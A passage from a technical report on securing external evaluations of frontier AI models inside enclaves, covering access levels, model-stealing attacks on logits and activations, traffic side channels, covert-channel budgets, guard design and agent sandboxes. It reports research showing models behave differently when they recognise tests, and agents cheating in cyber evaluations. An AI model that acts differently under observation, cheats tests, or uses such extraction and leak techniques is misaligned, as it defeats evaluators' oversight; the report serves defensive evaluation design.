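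Charnock and colleagues match the classes to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. They consider black-box access the minimum and grey-box access the state of the art. White-box access would go further, but they wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed model. The classes are too broad for a contract between the institute and the company, because grey-box access covers both a single token's probability and the full logits, which reveal much more about the model.

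### What text can show

An evaluator who receives only plain text from the model can find obvious dangerous abilities and prompts that get around its safeguards. Text reveals almost nothing about individual weights, but someone with enough of it can train an imitation. *JudgeStealer* (2026) calls this functionality extraction, as distinct from component extraction, which recovers the weights or architecture. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying the behaviour of commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, for under $300 each. Imitating a frontier language model would take far more data, and in the two-compartment design the transcripts never leave the enclave.

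The next level still returns text, but the company switches off its safety filters and provides a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. The company also shows the evaluator the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. An evaluator needs all of this to tell whether a model can't help with a biological weapon or merely declines to. This access exposes the weights only slightly more, but the replies may be dangerous, which is another reason to keep them in the evaluation compartment.

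Sampling controls need more care. Temperature, for example, sets how often the model picks an unlikely token. An evaluator wants to match the settings customers use, but someone who can vary them freely may be able to work out the model's underlying score for each token over many queries. The company can instead allow only a short list of settings.

### Token probabilities and logits

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Interfaces usually return the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities.

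Charnock and colleagues point out that probabilities give more accurate estimates than sampling. Suppose the model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator that samples replies needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. An evaluator that can read probabilities can feed the model that answer in a single pass and multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This works only for an exact wording, so it suits multiple-choice questions better than open-ended ones.

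Full logits reveal more about the model because of how its last layer works. The earlier layers turn a prompt p into a vector g(p) of h numbers, where h is the hidden width. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

logits = W · g(p)

In the example, each set of logits has 131,072 numbers, but the 16,384 numbers in g(p) determine all of them. Every set of logits that the model can produce therefore lies in a 16,384-dimensional subspace, much as every point on a flat sheet of paper needs only two coordinates, even if the sheet hangs in a three-dimensional room. An attacker can use this as follows:

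1. Collect the logits for more than h positions in the text and stack them into a matrix Q.
2. Compute the singular values of Q, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction. About h of them are large and the rest are close to zero, so counting the large ones gives the hidden width.
3. Use the same calculation, which writes Q as U · Σ · Vᵀ, to obtain the last layer. The product U · Σ equals W · G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix.

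G stays unknown because the model could represent its internal vectors in different coordinates and still produce the same logits. Most models scale each hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that this scaling narrows G to a rotation, which nobody can recover from the outputs. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives an algorithm that does this narrowing from log-probabilities.

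### What researchers recovered in 2024

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, carried out the attack on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. OpenAI's interface returned only the five highest log-probabilities, but users could add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers used a large bias B to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a reference token R. For each pushed token i,

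zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B,

where z stands for the original logits and y for the log-probabilities that the interface returned. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave every logit relative to R, which is all the attack needs.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
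| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the widths but asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. They estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

Google and OpenAI then restricted queries that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities, according to the Carlini team's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The restrictions made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic's interface had never offered a logit bias, so it was not vulnerable to the attack.

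Smaller leaks are harder to prevent. Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that 20 log-probabilities from a single call reveal which number format a model uses for its logits. They found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use a 16-bit format and Gemini 2.0 uses a 32-bit one. A query limit cannot stop an attack that needs only one call, but rounding the log-probabilities more coarsely might.

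The 2024 attacks did modest damage. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, and no obvious way to extend the method to the layer before it. That layer lies behind a nonlinear function, so the method's linear algebra doesn't work there. In the example, W has about 2.1 billion entries, or 0.2% of the model's parameters.

A company may still want to hide its model's width, because the width often indicates the total size. The harness could calculate the width entirely inside the evaluation compartment and then encode it in 14 bits of the summary. A summary of ten rounded pass rates can carry about 67 bits.

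### How many tokens an attack on the example would need

The number of queries the attack needs depends heavily on the interface. The table applies Carlini and colleagues' measured rates to the example's model. With log-probabilities and a bias, they recovered about four logits per query. With a bias but no log-probabilities, their most efficient method needed 3.7 queries per logit.

| What the interface offers | Output tokens to find the width | Output tokens to recover the last layer |
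|---|---|---|
| Full logits | About 16,400 | About 16,400 |
| Top five log-probabilities and a logit bias | 67 million | 540 million |
| Text and a logit bias | 1 billion | 8 billion |

With full logits, nine ordinary replies are enough to recover the last layer, so a query limit strict enough to prevent the attack would also prevent the evaluation. With the other two interfaces, the example run's 20 million output tokens are too few for the attack.

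The company can offer probabilities more safely by returning them only for a fixed list of tokens, such as the letters A to D in a multiple-choice test, and not letting the harness apply a logit bias. Carlini and colleagues note that finding the width requires logits for more tokens than the width. With a list of 100 tokens, the matrix Q can have at most 100 independent directions, however many queries the harness sends. Such a list would meet most evaluators' needs at little risk.

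The company could also disguise the width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding extra dimensions filled with small random noise. The method changes the model's outputs slightly, so the parties would have to agree that the disguised model is close enough to the product.

### Why capacity is not the same as theft

Comparing the size of the output with the size of the secret gives a simple bound on a leak. The example's output is 43 MB as text, so it would take more than 23,000 runs to carry 1 TB of weights. The full logits are 5.2 TB, about five times the size of the weights. But the logits contain a lot of repetition. Someone who knows W can compress each set to 16,384 numbers, reducing the total to about 0.66 TB, or two-thirds of the size of the weights.

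Nobody knows how to turn those 0.66 TB into two-thirds of the model. The logits are the results of calculations with the weights, and many of them repeat the same information about the weights. Older attacks did recover whole networks, but only small ones that use a simple function called ReLU between layers. Carlini and colleagues give five reasons why those attacks fail on production language models:

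- The models accept only tokens, so an attacker cannot make tiny changes to the input and watch the effect.
- They use functions other than ReLU.
- They contain parts, such as attention, that the attacks cannot handle.
- They are orders of magnitude larger.
- Their outputs have limited precision.

Capacity matters more if an attacker controls the serving code. Suppose a malicious harness sends a malformed message that takes over the serving compartment. The hijacked code could then write raw weights into the fields meant for logits, and the 16,384-dimensional limit would not apply. It could send all 1 TB in about half an hour, a fifth of the run. Over a text-only link, the same attacker could move 43 MB. The weights would still have to get out of the evaluation compartment, but the company would be relying on one barrier instead of the two it had planned. This risk is a better argument against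 full logits than the theft of a single layer.

### The case for activations and steering

The strongest case for deeper access concerns models that can tell when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that such a model might behave well in the test and differently after release. Apollo Research tests frontier models for deception, so it would benefit from the access it recommends, but the paper cites several experiments in support.

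In one experiment, Apollo and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed its reasoning about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that reasoning about being tested changes the model's behavior. It is weaker evidence that evaluators need white-box access, because editing the model's written reasoning requires only a text interface that accepts a partly written reply, which the company could offer without exposing any activations.

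Other experiments do need access to the model's internals. Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model with probes, simple formulas meant to detect a particular concept in a model's activations. In 6.5% of cases the probes found signs that the model knew it was being tested, while the model mentioned this in writing in only 0.8%. The 6.5% figure is less certain than a count of written statements, because a probe can respond to something that merely accompanies the concept it is meant to detect. Anthropic also used steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, to suppress the sense of being tested in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour became somewhat more common. An evaluator limited to the model's text would have missed both results.

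Apollo Research recommends that outside evaluators get a model's activations by default when they suspect it of hiding its abilities. It also recommends giving them the same kinds of access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary. The institute could start by requesting this equal access, because a company can't easily argue that a method it used itself is useless.

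### What activations and gradients reveal

A recorded activation vector reveals the hidden width, which is the number of entries in the vector. It can also make theft much easier. If the harness records both the vector x that enters a weight matrix W and the vector y = W · x that comes out, it can solve for the whole matrix from 16,384 independent pairs, apart from rounding errors. Nine replies contain that many tokens, although matrices that process only some of the tokens require more replies. Repeating this at every layer would avoid the nonlinear functions that stop the attack on logits.

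The company should therefore never allow recordings of both the input and the output of the same matrix. Recording one vector per layer is safer, because several nonlinear steps separate consecutive recordings. An attacker could still train an imitation of each layer separately, which is probably easier than imitating the whole model.

Steering removes the first of the five obstacles, because it lets an attacker make tiny changes to the model's internal numbers and observe the result. Full logits would also give the attacker precise outputs. A harness that is allowed to steer the model should therefore receive only text or a few coarse scores.

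Gradients show which parts of an input influenced an answer, so an evaluator can use them to search systematically for prompts that break a safeguard instead of guessing. Gradients also carry the most direct information about the weights. For a single matrix, the gradient at the input is a weighted sum of the matrix's rows. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 result in which gradients were enough to copy a two-layer ReLU network almost exactly. Charnock and colleagues warn that white-box access might let evaluators recover "even weights", but the study they cite offers only limited support for this. According to Carlini and colleagues, the attackers in that study already had most of the model, which was public, and extracted only a private final layer.

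### An interface that returns measurements

The serving compartment can apply an evaluator's probe and return the result, so the evaluator doesn't need to receive the activations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard for such requests, the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface. The interface would expose "analytical signals" without the raw parameters, while a separate set of controls would limit what leaves the enclave. The proposal includes three deployment options that divide trust differently between the parties. It describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for production and the interface as still needing to be built and tested.

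Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a similar system. It offers four functions, according to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026): recording activations, steering, computing gradients at the input, and analysing which of the model's specialised parts, called experts, process each token. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) had earlier made the general case that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks.

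In the two-compartment design, a probe could work like this:

1. The harness sends two sets of prompts, for instance some that look like tests and some that look like ordinary use.
2. The serving compartment averages the activations for each set at an agreed layer and subtracts one average from the other. It stores the resulting direction under a label.
3. During the run, it multiplies each token's activation vector by this direction and returns one number.
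4. To steer the model, the harness names the label and a strength, and receives text.

The scores for the whole run take up about 40 MB, compared with 0.66 TB for the activations. The parties also have to limit the number of directions, because each direction reveals one number about a vector with 16,384 entries. A harness that could use 16,384 independent directions could reconstruct the vector completely. With 50 directions, it can recover only a small part of it.

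Secret inference code makes the interface harder to build. Fast kernels often combine several operations and never store the intermediate values that a probe needs, so the model owner would have to add code to record them. The evaluator also cannot read the code that produces the scores, so it cannot directly tell real scores from invented ones. It could include a few checks, such as prompts openly labeled as tests, and see whether the scores rise as expected, though a dishonest owner might anticipate the obvious ones.

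### What recording activations costs

Pour Demain tested the idea on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight H200 GPUs in an enclave. The test used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies activations out of vLLM. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave platform, report that confidential mode slowed the work by 33 to 38%.

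Most of this came from the way vllm-lens runs the model. Its hooks are small pieces of Python, which don't run when the GPU replays a recorded CUDA graph. The tool therefore switches to eager mode, in which the processor sends every operation separately and incurs the encryption delay each time. A comparison separates the two effects:

| Set-up | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Added time |
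|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| vLLM in eager mode | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vLLM in eager mode with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

These times appear to come from a second model, because McCann-Sayles and Verma list separate figures for GLM-5.1 (6.7% with CUDA graphs and 33.4% with vllm-lens).

The percentages understate the slowdown an evaluator would notice. Eager mode makes the model about 3.5 times slower even without encryption. Switching from ordinary serving to vllm-lens in an enclave raises the time from 0.445 to 2.168 seconds, almost a fivefold increase. At that rate, the example's run of just under three hours would take between 13 and 14 hours. Newer hardware may not help. Phala, another vendor, found that the same vLLM software lost about 10% in confidential mode on an RTX Pro 6000 but about 26% on the much faster B300,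 because the encrypted path had not sped up along with the rest of the GPU.

Better software should reduce the slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping only the recorded layers in eager mode and running the others from CUDA graphs, though nobody had built this when they wrote. An evaluator can also save time by recording activations for only a sample of its prompts. If it recorded them for 500 of the example's 10,000 prompts, the slow part of the run would take about 40 minutes.

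### Budgets that last longer than a session

A query limit works only if it covers every session with the same model. Suppose the model's hidden width is 16,384, and the institute asks 10,000 multiple-choice questions and receives the full logits for each answer token. The harness then has 10,000 sets of logits, which show only that the width is at least 10,000. After a second session with 10,000 new questions, it has more than 16,384 sets and can compute the width and the last layer, because the last layer didn't change between sessions. Similarly, a harness that receives five log-probabilities and can apply a logit bias would need four runs of 20 million tokens to find the width.

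Carlini and colleagues considered such limits for public interfaces and found several problems. The limit must not depend on the true width, or it would reveal it. The provider must also record every user's queries. Attackers can open many accounts, so the provider would need to pool all users' records, which would threaten their privacy.

Some parts of setting a query limit are easier in a double-blind evaluation, where the company knows who the evaluators are. But two evaluators could combine their data, so those that might cooperate should share one query budget. Keeping count across runs is harder, because erasing the compartments after a run also erases any counter inside them, and the host could reset a counter on its own disk by restoring an old copy.

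The parties can keep the count themselves. At the end of a run, the guard, which enforces the budget, signs a statement of how much the harness has used. Both parties store the statement, and the next launch manifest sets the starting count to the latest total. To stop a harness from crashing on purpose to keep its usage from being counted, the system can deduct the full allowance at the start and restore the unused part only after the run finishes normally.

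The budget should belong to the model's weights and not to the contract or the calendar. A new model can start with a new budget, but a minor update should inherit the old one, because most of its weights will be nearly the same. The parties also need separate totals for different kinds of access:

| Access | What to count | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Output tokens | Generous, since text reveals little about the weights |
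| Log-probabilities for a fixed list | Different tokens on all lists so far | A few hundred |
| Full logits | Positions in the text | A few thousand, set without reference to the width |
| Probes and steering | Different directions at each layer | A few dozen |
| Raw activations or gradients | Vectors for each layer | None by default |

These limits are a matter of judgement, because no published attack shows how much a frontier model's activations reveal in practice. The company can start with low limits and raise them as it gains experience, but it cannot take back information a harness has already extracted.

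For its main test, the institute should ask for text from a helpful-only version of the model, with the filters off and the chain of thought visible. It should also request log-probabilities for the model's multiple-choice answers, and scores from probes run on a few hundred prompts to see whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The institute doesn't need full logits or gradients to find out whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon, and asking for them would give the company a good reason to refuse.

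## Building the guard that carries messages between the compartments

The guard enforces the agreed limits on what the harness can request and receive. It also blocks anything the parties didn't plan for, such as a malformed message that exploits a bug in the other compartment. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain has demonstrated access and export controls inside an enclave, but they don't describe the messages those controls handle, so the institute and the company would have to define their own message format.

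### The message format

Every message of one kind should have the same fields in the same order and take up the same number of bytes, with zeros in unused places. A request in the example could look like this:

| Request field | Type | Size | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format version | Whole number | 2 bytes | 1 |
| Request number | Whole number | 4 bytes | One more than the last request |
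| Output type | Code | 1 byte | Types listed in the launch manifest |
| Sampling setting | Code | 1 byte | Settings listed in the launch manifest |
| Maximum reply length | Whole number | 2 bytes | 1 to 2,048 tokens |
| Prompt length | Whole number | 2 bytes | 1 to 512 tokens |
| Prompt | 512 token numbers | 2,048 bytes | 0 to 131,071 each |

The reply is simpler:

| Reply field | Type | Size | Permitted values |
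|---|---|---|---|
| Format version | Whole number | 2 bytes | 1 |
| Request number | Whole number | 4 bytes | Same as in the request |
| Status | Code | 1 byte | Complete, cut off at the limit, or failed |
| Reply length | Whole number | 2 bytes | 0 to the requested maximum |
| Reply | 2,048 token numbers | 8,192 bytes | 0 to 131,071 each |

Every request takes 2,060 bytes and every reply takes 8,201. The whole run comes to about 103 MB. The tokens alone would take 92 MB, so the padding adds only about 11 MB.

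Token probabilities and probe scores need their own reply formats, with a fixed number of places. Each value should be a whole number on an agreed scale, because the usual 32-bit format for decimals has more than 16 million ways to write "not a number", and code could hide data in the choice. The final summary also needs a format, such as ten one-byte percentages from 0 to 100.

There is no field for error descriptions because the harness needs only the status code, and an ordinary error from GPU software may list the sizes of the arrays involved, which could reveal the model's hidden width.

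Sending tokens requires the owner to share its tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens. If the owner refuses, the messages can carry plain text instead, but the guard is then more complicated because it also has to check the text's encoding.

### One request from start to finish

Web services often use JSON, a text format that lets a sender arrange fields in any order and even repeat one. Two programs may read a repeated field differently, so the guard could approve one value while the serving code acts on the other. A format that gives each field a fixed position prevents this because there is only one way to read a message.

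Suppose the harness sends prompt number 4,217, in a batch of 600:

1. The harness converts the prompt into 300 tokens, fills the other 212 places with zeros, encrypts the request and sends it to the guard.
2. The guard decrypts the request and verifies its authentication tag. It checks the total length and then each field. If anything is wrong, it rejects the request without trying to repair it.
3. The guard checks its counters, which show 4,216 requests so far. It reserves one more request and 2,048 output tokens. If either would exceed the budget, it stops the run.
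4. The guard writes a new request from the values it has checked, instead of forwarding the original bytes. It records the request in the log and encrypts it for the serving compartment.
5. The small reviewed program that operates the serving compartment's link passes the request to the owner's code, which generates 1,870 tokens. The link program pads the reply and holds it until a fixed release time.
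6. The guard checks that the reply has the right request number, a permitted status and length, valid tokens, and zeros everywhere else.
7. The guard sends a fresh copy to the harness, returns the 178 unused tokens to the budget and adds the reply to the log.

If the reply breaks a rule, the guard discards it and sends the harness a standard failure reply. The request still counts against the budget. After an agreed number of failures the run ends, and the owner learns only that it failed.

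### Keeping the guard small enough to check

Both parties have to trust the guard, so both must be able to check it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bugs in the code that reads incoming data can let an attacker take over an enclave or extract its memory. They recommend making the source code available to every party, starting from an empty container image and adding only necessary software. They add that if one party alone builds the program, the others can't be sure it matches the source. Both parties should therefore build the guard and compare the results.

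*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, applies the same idea to checking how others use their AI hardware. In its design, minimal trusted components handle hashing, comparison and the release of information, while separate hardware does the heavy computation.

A guard with a few fixed message formats, some counters, a clock and a log probably needs fewer than 2,000 lines of code, plus an encryption library. An engineer from each side could read that in a few days. Reading alone misses bugs, but three other methods can help.

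Writing the guard in a memory-safe language such as Rust prevents a common way of taking it over. In C, a message that gives a false length can make a program write past the end of an array and overwrite its own memory. Rust checks the array's bounds and stops the program instead. Rust does not catch mistakes in the guard's rules, such as counting tokens only after sending them. Reviewers also have to look closely at any sections where the programmer has switched the checks off.

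Fuzzing means feeding a program millions of malformed messages to see whether it crashes or accepts one that it should reject. It works well on short, fixed formats. If each party writes its own parser, they can also run both parsers on the same messages. Whenever one accepts a message that the other rejects, at least one has a bug or the specification is unclear. Fuzzing cannot show that a parser is free of bugs.

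A formal proof could establish that, for every possible message, the parser accepts exactly what the format permits, never reads outside the message, and never lets a counter pass its limit. The seL4 proofs took years for 8,830 lines of C, but the guard is much smaller and its rules are simpler. Some tools can generate both a parser and its proof from a description of the format. A proof of this kind would not cover timing, or the operating system and processor underneath.

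The institute and the company should write the guard in a memory-safe language and fuzz it from the start, then try to prove the parser and the counters correct, since a mistake there would do the most damage.

### What encrypted chatbot traffic reveals

Even when the guard's messages are encrypted, the host can see their size and timing. Research on chatbots shows how much an observer can learn from these. Chatbots usually stream a reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used packet sizes to work out how many characters each token contained.

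In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether classifiers trained on the sizes and timings of encrypted packets could pick out conversations about one subject. They asked 28 commercial models whether money laundering is legal, in 100 different wordings repeated 100 times each, and mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find 5 to 20% of the target conversations without a false alarm, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering. That estimate extrapolates from the test data, which included too few unrelated questions to confirm such a low false-alarm rate directly.

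*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that tries to reconstruct whole conversations from their traffic. The attacker first uses the same application to collect sample conversations and their traffic. A language model then writes a reply that fits the victim's traffic, guesses the prompt behind it, and refines both over several rounds. On medical and legal applications, the attack recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation, despite the defences already in use.

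Methods that speed up inference can add to the leak. In speculative decoding, a system drafts several tokens using little compute. The main model then checks the draft, and the number of tokens it accepts depends on the text. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) cites an attack that used the resulting packet sizes to identify queries with over 90% accuracy.

If the serving compartment streamed its replies, the company could mount similar attacks with the host's help. It would be better placed than the researchers because it can run its own model on as many practice prompts as it likes. It would not need to put anything malicious in its inference code.

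After Microsoft disclosed *Whisper Leak*, OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Mistral added random text of varying length to their streamed replies, according to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*. McDonald and Bar Or measured this defence and two others on GPT-4o mini. Their scores combine the share of target conversations the classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 100% is perfect.

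| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in chunks |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect, but sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. Still, none of the three defences is strong enough for prompts the institute cannot replace.

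### Fixed sizes and fixed times

*Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) treats size and timing as separate mechanisms, with padding changing only the sizes of messages and delays changing only their timing. The guard's fixed formats deal with size, but the parties still have to control timing. This is easier in an evaluation than in a chatbot because nobody is waiting to read the text.

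The fewer moments at which the serving compartment can send something, the less its timing can reveal. Suppose hostile code can signal one bit each time it sends by being slightly early or late:

| When replies leave | Sending times in the run | Possible leak |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 20 million | 20 million bits, or about 3,900 prompts |
| One whole reply at a time | 10,000 | 10,000 bits, or two prompts |
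| In batches of 600 | 17 | 17 bits, or one token |

Code with a precise clock could send more than one bit each time, so the batches should also leave on a fixed schedule. The link program inside the serving compartment has to keep this schedule, because the host can watch the link between the serving machine and the guard. At each release time, the program sends 600 encrypted messages of equal size, with dummies in place of any replies that aren't ready.

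The interval adds some waiting. A batch in the example takes about ten minutes. If the parties set the interval to 12 minutes to allow for slow batches, the run takes about 3.4 hours instead of just under three.

An evaluator who wants to talk to the model live will find this too slow, but can delay the streamed reply instead. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) does this to hide whether a service has reused cached work for a prompt, since reuse makes the first token arrive sooner. If a gateway holds back only the first token, the tokens behind it pile up and arrive in a burst, so *Mirage* delays every part of the reply by the same amount. The GPU can work on other requests during the delay.

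Hiding the cache completely means delaying every reply until about when the slowest uncached ones would start. Caching can cut the wait by up to 73%, so a live user would lose most of that benefit. Yan and Zhang don't address leaks through the number of tokens in a reply. Fixed-size replies would hide that number.

Some signals bypass the guard. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a program on one GPU that inferred the length of replies from a language model on another GPU. The program timed its own work, which slowed down when the model used the server's main memory. Its inferences scored from 0.95 to 0.998 across several models.

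Those models kept part of their data in main memory. The model in the example fits on its GPUs, so the effect may be weaker in that case. Padding the messages would not help against such a program, which is another reason for the institute to rent the whole server.

### How long a leak would take

Since some channels will remain, the parties need to know how much information could escape at a given leak rate. Dividing the 51 million bits in the institute's prompts by the rate gives the time needed to leak them all. The last column assumes a run of ten hours, which allows for slower software and repeated questions.

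| Leak rate | Time to leak every prompt | Loss in a ten-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | About 16 years | 3,600 bits, less than one prompt |
| 1 bit per second | About 590 days | 36,000 bits, about seven prompts |
| 100 bits per second | About 6 days | 3.6 million bits, about 700 prompts |

The real loss could be greater, because the serving code can use the model to compress the prompts. If compression reduces them to 4 bits per token, a 1-bit-per-second channel would leak the whole set in only 139 days, and about 30 prompts in a ten-hour run.

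The code can also send selected information about the prompts instead of their full text. Ten bits can identify a prompt's subject from a list of 1,000, so 36,000 bits could reveal the subjects of 3,600 prompts. An owner that wanted to train its model to do badly on the test might find that more useful than the full text of seven prompts.

The institute can calculate the maximum combined rate of all the channels from the loss it will accept. If it can tolerate losing one compressed prompt, or 1,200 bits, in ten hours, the combined rate must stay below 0.033 bits per second. The Orange Book recommended that designers be able to log the use of channels that might exceed 0.1 bits per second, about three times that limit.

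To test the system against this limit, the parties can write a serving program that leaks on purpose, run it on invented prompts and see how much a receiver on the host can decode. If the receiver decodes too much, the channel is too fast. Even if it decodes nothing, a better receiver might succeed, so the institute should leave a wide margin.

### The audit log

The guard keeps a log in case the parties disagree about what happened during a run. The company might suspect that the harness exceeded its budget, or the institute might have to prove which prompts it used. However, information could leak through the log as well.

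If the owner could read the length of each reply, the serving code could leak prompts through its choice of lengths. Choosing among 2,048 lengths conveys 11 bits per reply, so 10,000 replies could carry 110,000 bits, enough for about 21 prompts. The exact total of output tokens alone could carry about 24 bits, but rounding it up to the next 100,000 reduces this to fewer than eight.

The evaluator should not receive the full log either, because reply timing reveals something about how the owner's software works. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of a model's weights or serving code can be highly sensitive.

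| Information | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the launch manifest and the guard | Both parties |
| Whether the run finished, and its rounded totals | Both parties |
| Final hash of the log | Both parties |
| Length, status and time of each message | Nobody, unless both parties agree to open the log |
| Salted hash of each message | Nobody, unless both parties agree to open the log |
| Prompts, replies and the owner's error messages | Nobody, because the guard does not record them |

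The guard encrypts the detailed entries and gives each party half of the key. In a dispute, the parties can combine the halves inside another enclave and decrypt only the relevant entries.

A plain hash of a prompt would let a reader test guesses, for instance by hashing every question in a known benchmark. The guard therefore adds a long random number, called a salt, to each message before hashing it, and keeps the salt in the encrypted entry. To prove later that it sent a particular prompt, the institute reveals the prompt, and the enclave hashes it with the stored salt and checks for a match.

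Hash chaining exposes later changes to the log. The chain starts with a hash of the launch manifest, and each new hash covers the previous one as well as the new entry:

hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function. If someone alters, deletes or reorders an entry, every hash from that point on changes. The final hash then no longer matches the one that the guard signed and both parties stored when the run ended.

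The chain protects entries only after the guard has written them. A faulty guard could record something false and chain it correctly. The host could also cut the power before the guard signs the final hash, leaving entries unprotected. To limit this to at most one batch, the guard can send both parties the current hash at each release time. Hostile serving code might try to choose replies that make these hashes encode a message to the owner, but it doesn't know the salts, so it can't predict the hashes.

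## Running agent tasks and tools without a network

The guard's message formats suit a list of questions, where each prompt gets one reply. Many evaluations also test agents, which are models that pursue a goal through a series of actions. For example, the institute might give the model a folder of laboratory data and ask it to find out why an experiment failed. The model writes a command, reads the output and decides what to do next. It may install software, write its own programs and keep working for hours.

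The programs a model writes during a test are a third kind of untrusted code, after the owner's inference code and the evaluator's harness, and nobody can review them in advance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an evaluator should expect an agent to use any answer key it can reach.

An agent's commands may not come from the model. They arrive as tokens produced by the owner's inference code, which could replace a command with a program the owner wrote beforehand. An evaluator that runs these commands should therefore assume that the owner can run code on the evaluator's machine.

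### A compartment for the tools

The agent's commands should run in a separate tool compartment. It holds the files and software for the tasks, but not the answers, the scoring rules or the rest of the secret prompts. In the institute's set-up, the compartment is a second confidential VM on the evaluation server, so a break-in to that VM doesn't expose the harness.

A small launcher that both parties have reviewed starts the tool VM. The harness shouldn't start it, because the company can't read the harness and couldn't tell whether it had given the tools a network connection. The evaluator supplies the software and task files as an encrypted disk image. The launch manifest lists the launcher's measurement, the image's hash and the tool VM's only connection, which is to the harness.

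One action works like this:

1. The model's reply, which contains a command, passes through the guard to the harness.
2. The harness checks that the task allows this kind of command and sends it to the tool compartment.
3. The tool compartment runs the command, with limits on time, memory and disk space, and returns the output.
4. The harness cuts the output to an agreed length and converts it to tokens.
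5. The harness sends these tokens through the guard as part of the next request.

The tool compartment has no direct connection to the serving compartment. If it had one, an agent could query the model without the queries counting against its budget, and a program in the tool compartment could attack the software that holds the weights. The evaluator supplies the disk image, so it could plant such a program.

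The return path is a risk for the evaluator because a hostile program can craft output that exploits a bug in the harness. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* mentions a similar danger, that agents might use injection attacks to reach the testing framework's code. The harness should therefore read tool output with a small, simple parser and never execute any of it.

### Connecting the Inspect framework

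Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for testing models, already separates the harness from the tools by running the harness outside the sandbox and sending commands in. AISI has helped METR and Apollo Research adopt its sandboxing software, so many evaluators may already have tests built this way.

AISI's *Sandboxing* describes the interface's main functions. exec() runs a command, read_file() reads files from the sandbox, and write_file() writes files to it. An evaluator can write its own versions that forward each call to the tool compartment, and AISI's *Sandboxes* explains how to add them to Inspect. The tests should then need few changes.

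Some of Inspect's default settings don't suit a double-blind test:

- Command output can be up to 10 MB. At roughly four characters per token, that is 2.5 million tokens, so the harness needs a much lower limit. The built-in sandboxes also drop the beginning of longer output without reporting an error.
- Inspect may repeat a command that has timed out. The evaluator should turn this off for commands that change something, or the change could happen twice.
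- If the evaluator provides no configuration file, Inspect's Docker sandbox has no network. A custom file replaces that default, and unless it also switches the network off, Docker allows outgoing internet connections. In a tool VM without an outside connection, this mistake does no harm.

AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists a wrapper that restricts which commands an agent can run and which files it can open. The wrapper prevents some accidents, but an agent that can write programs can often use the allowed commands to get the same result as a blocked one.

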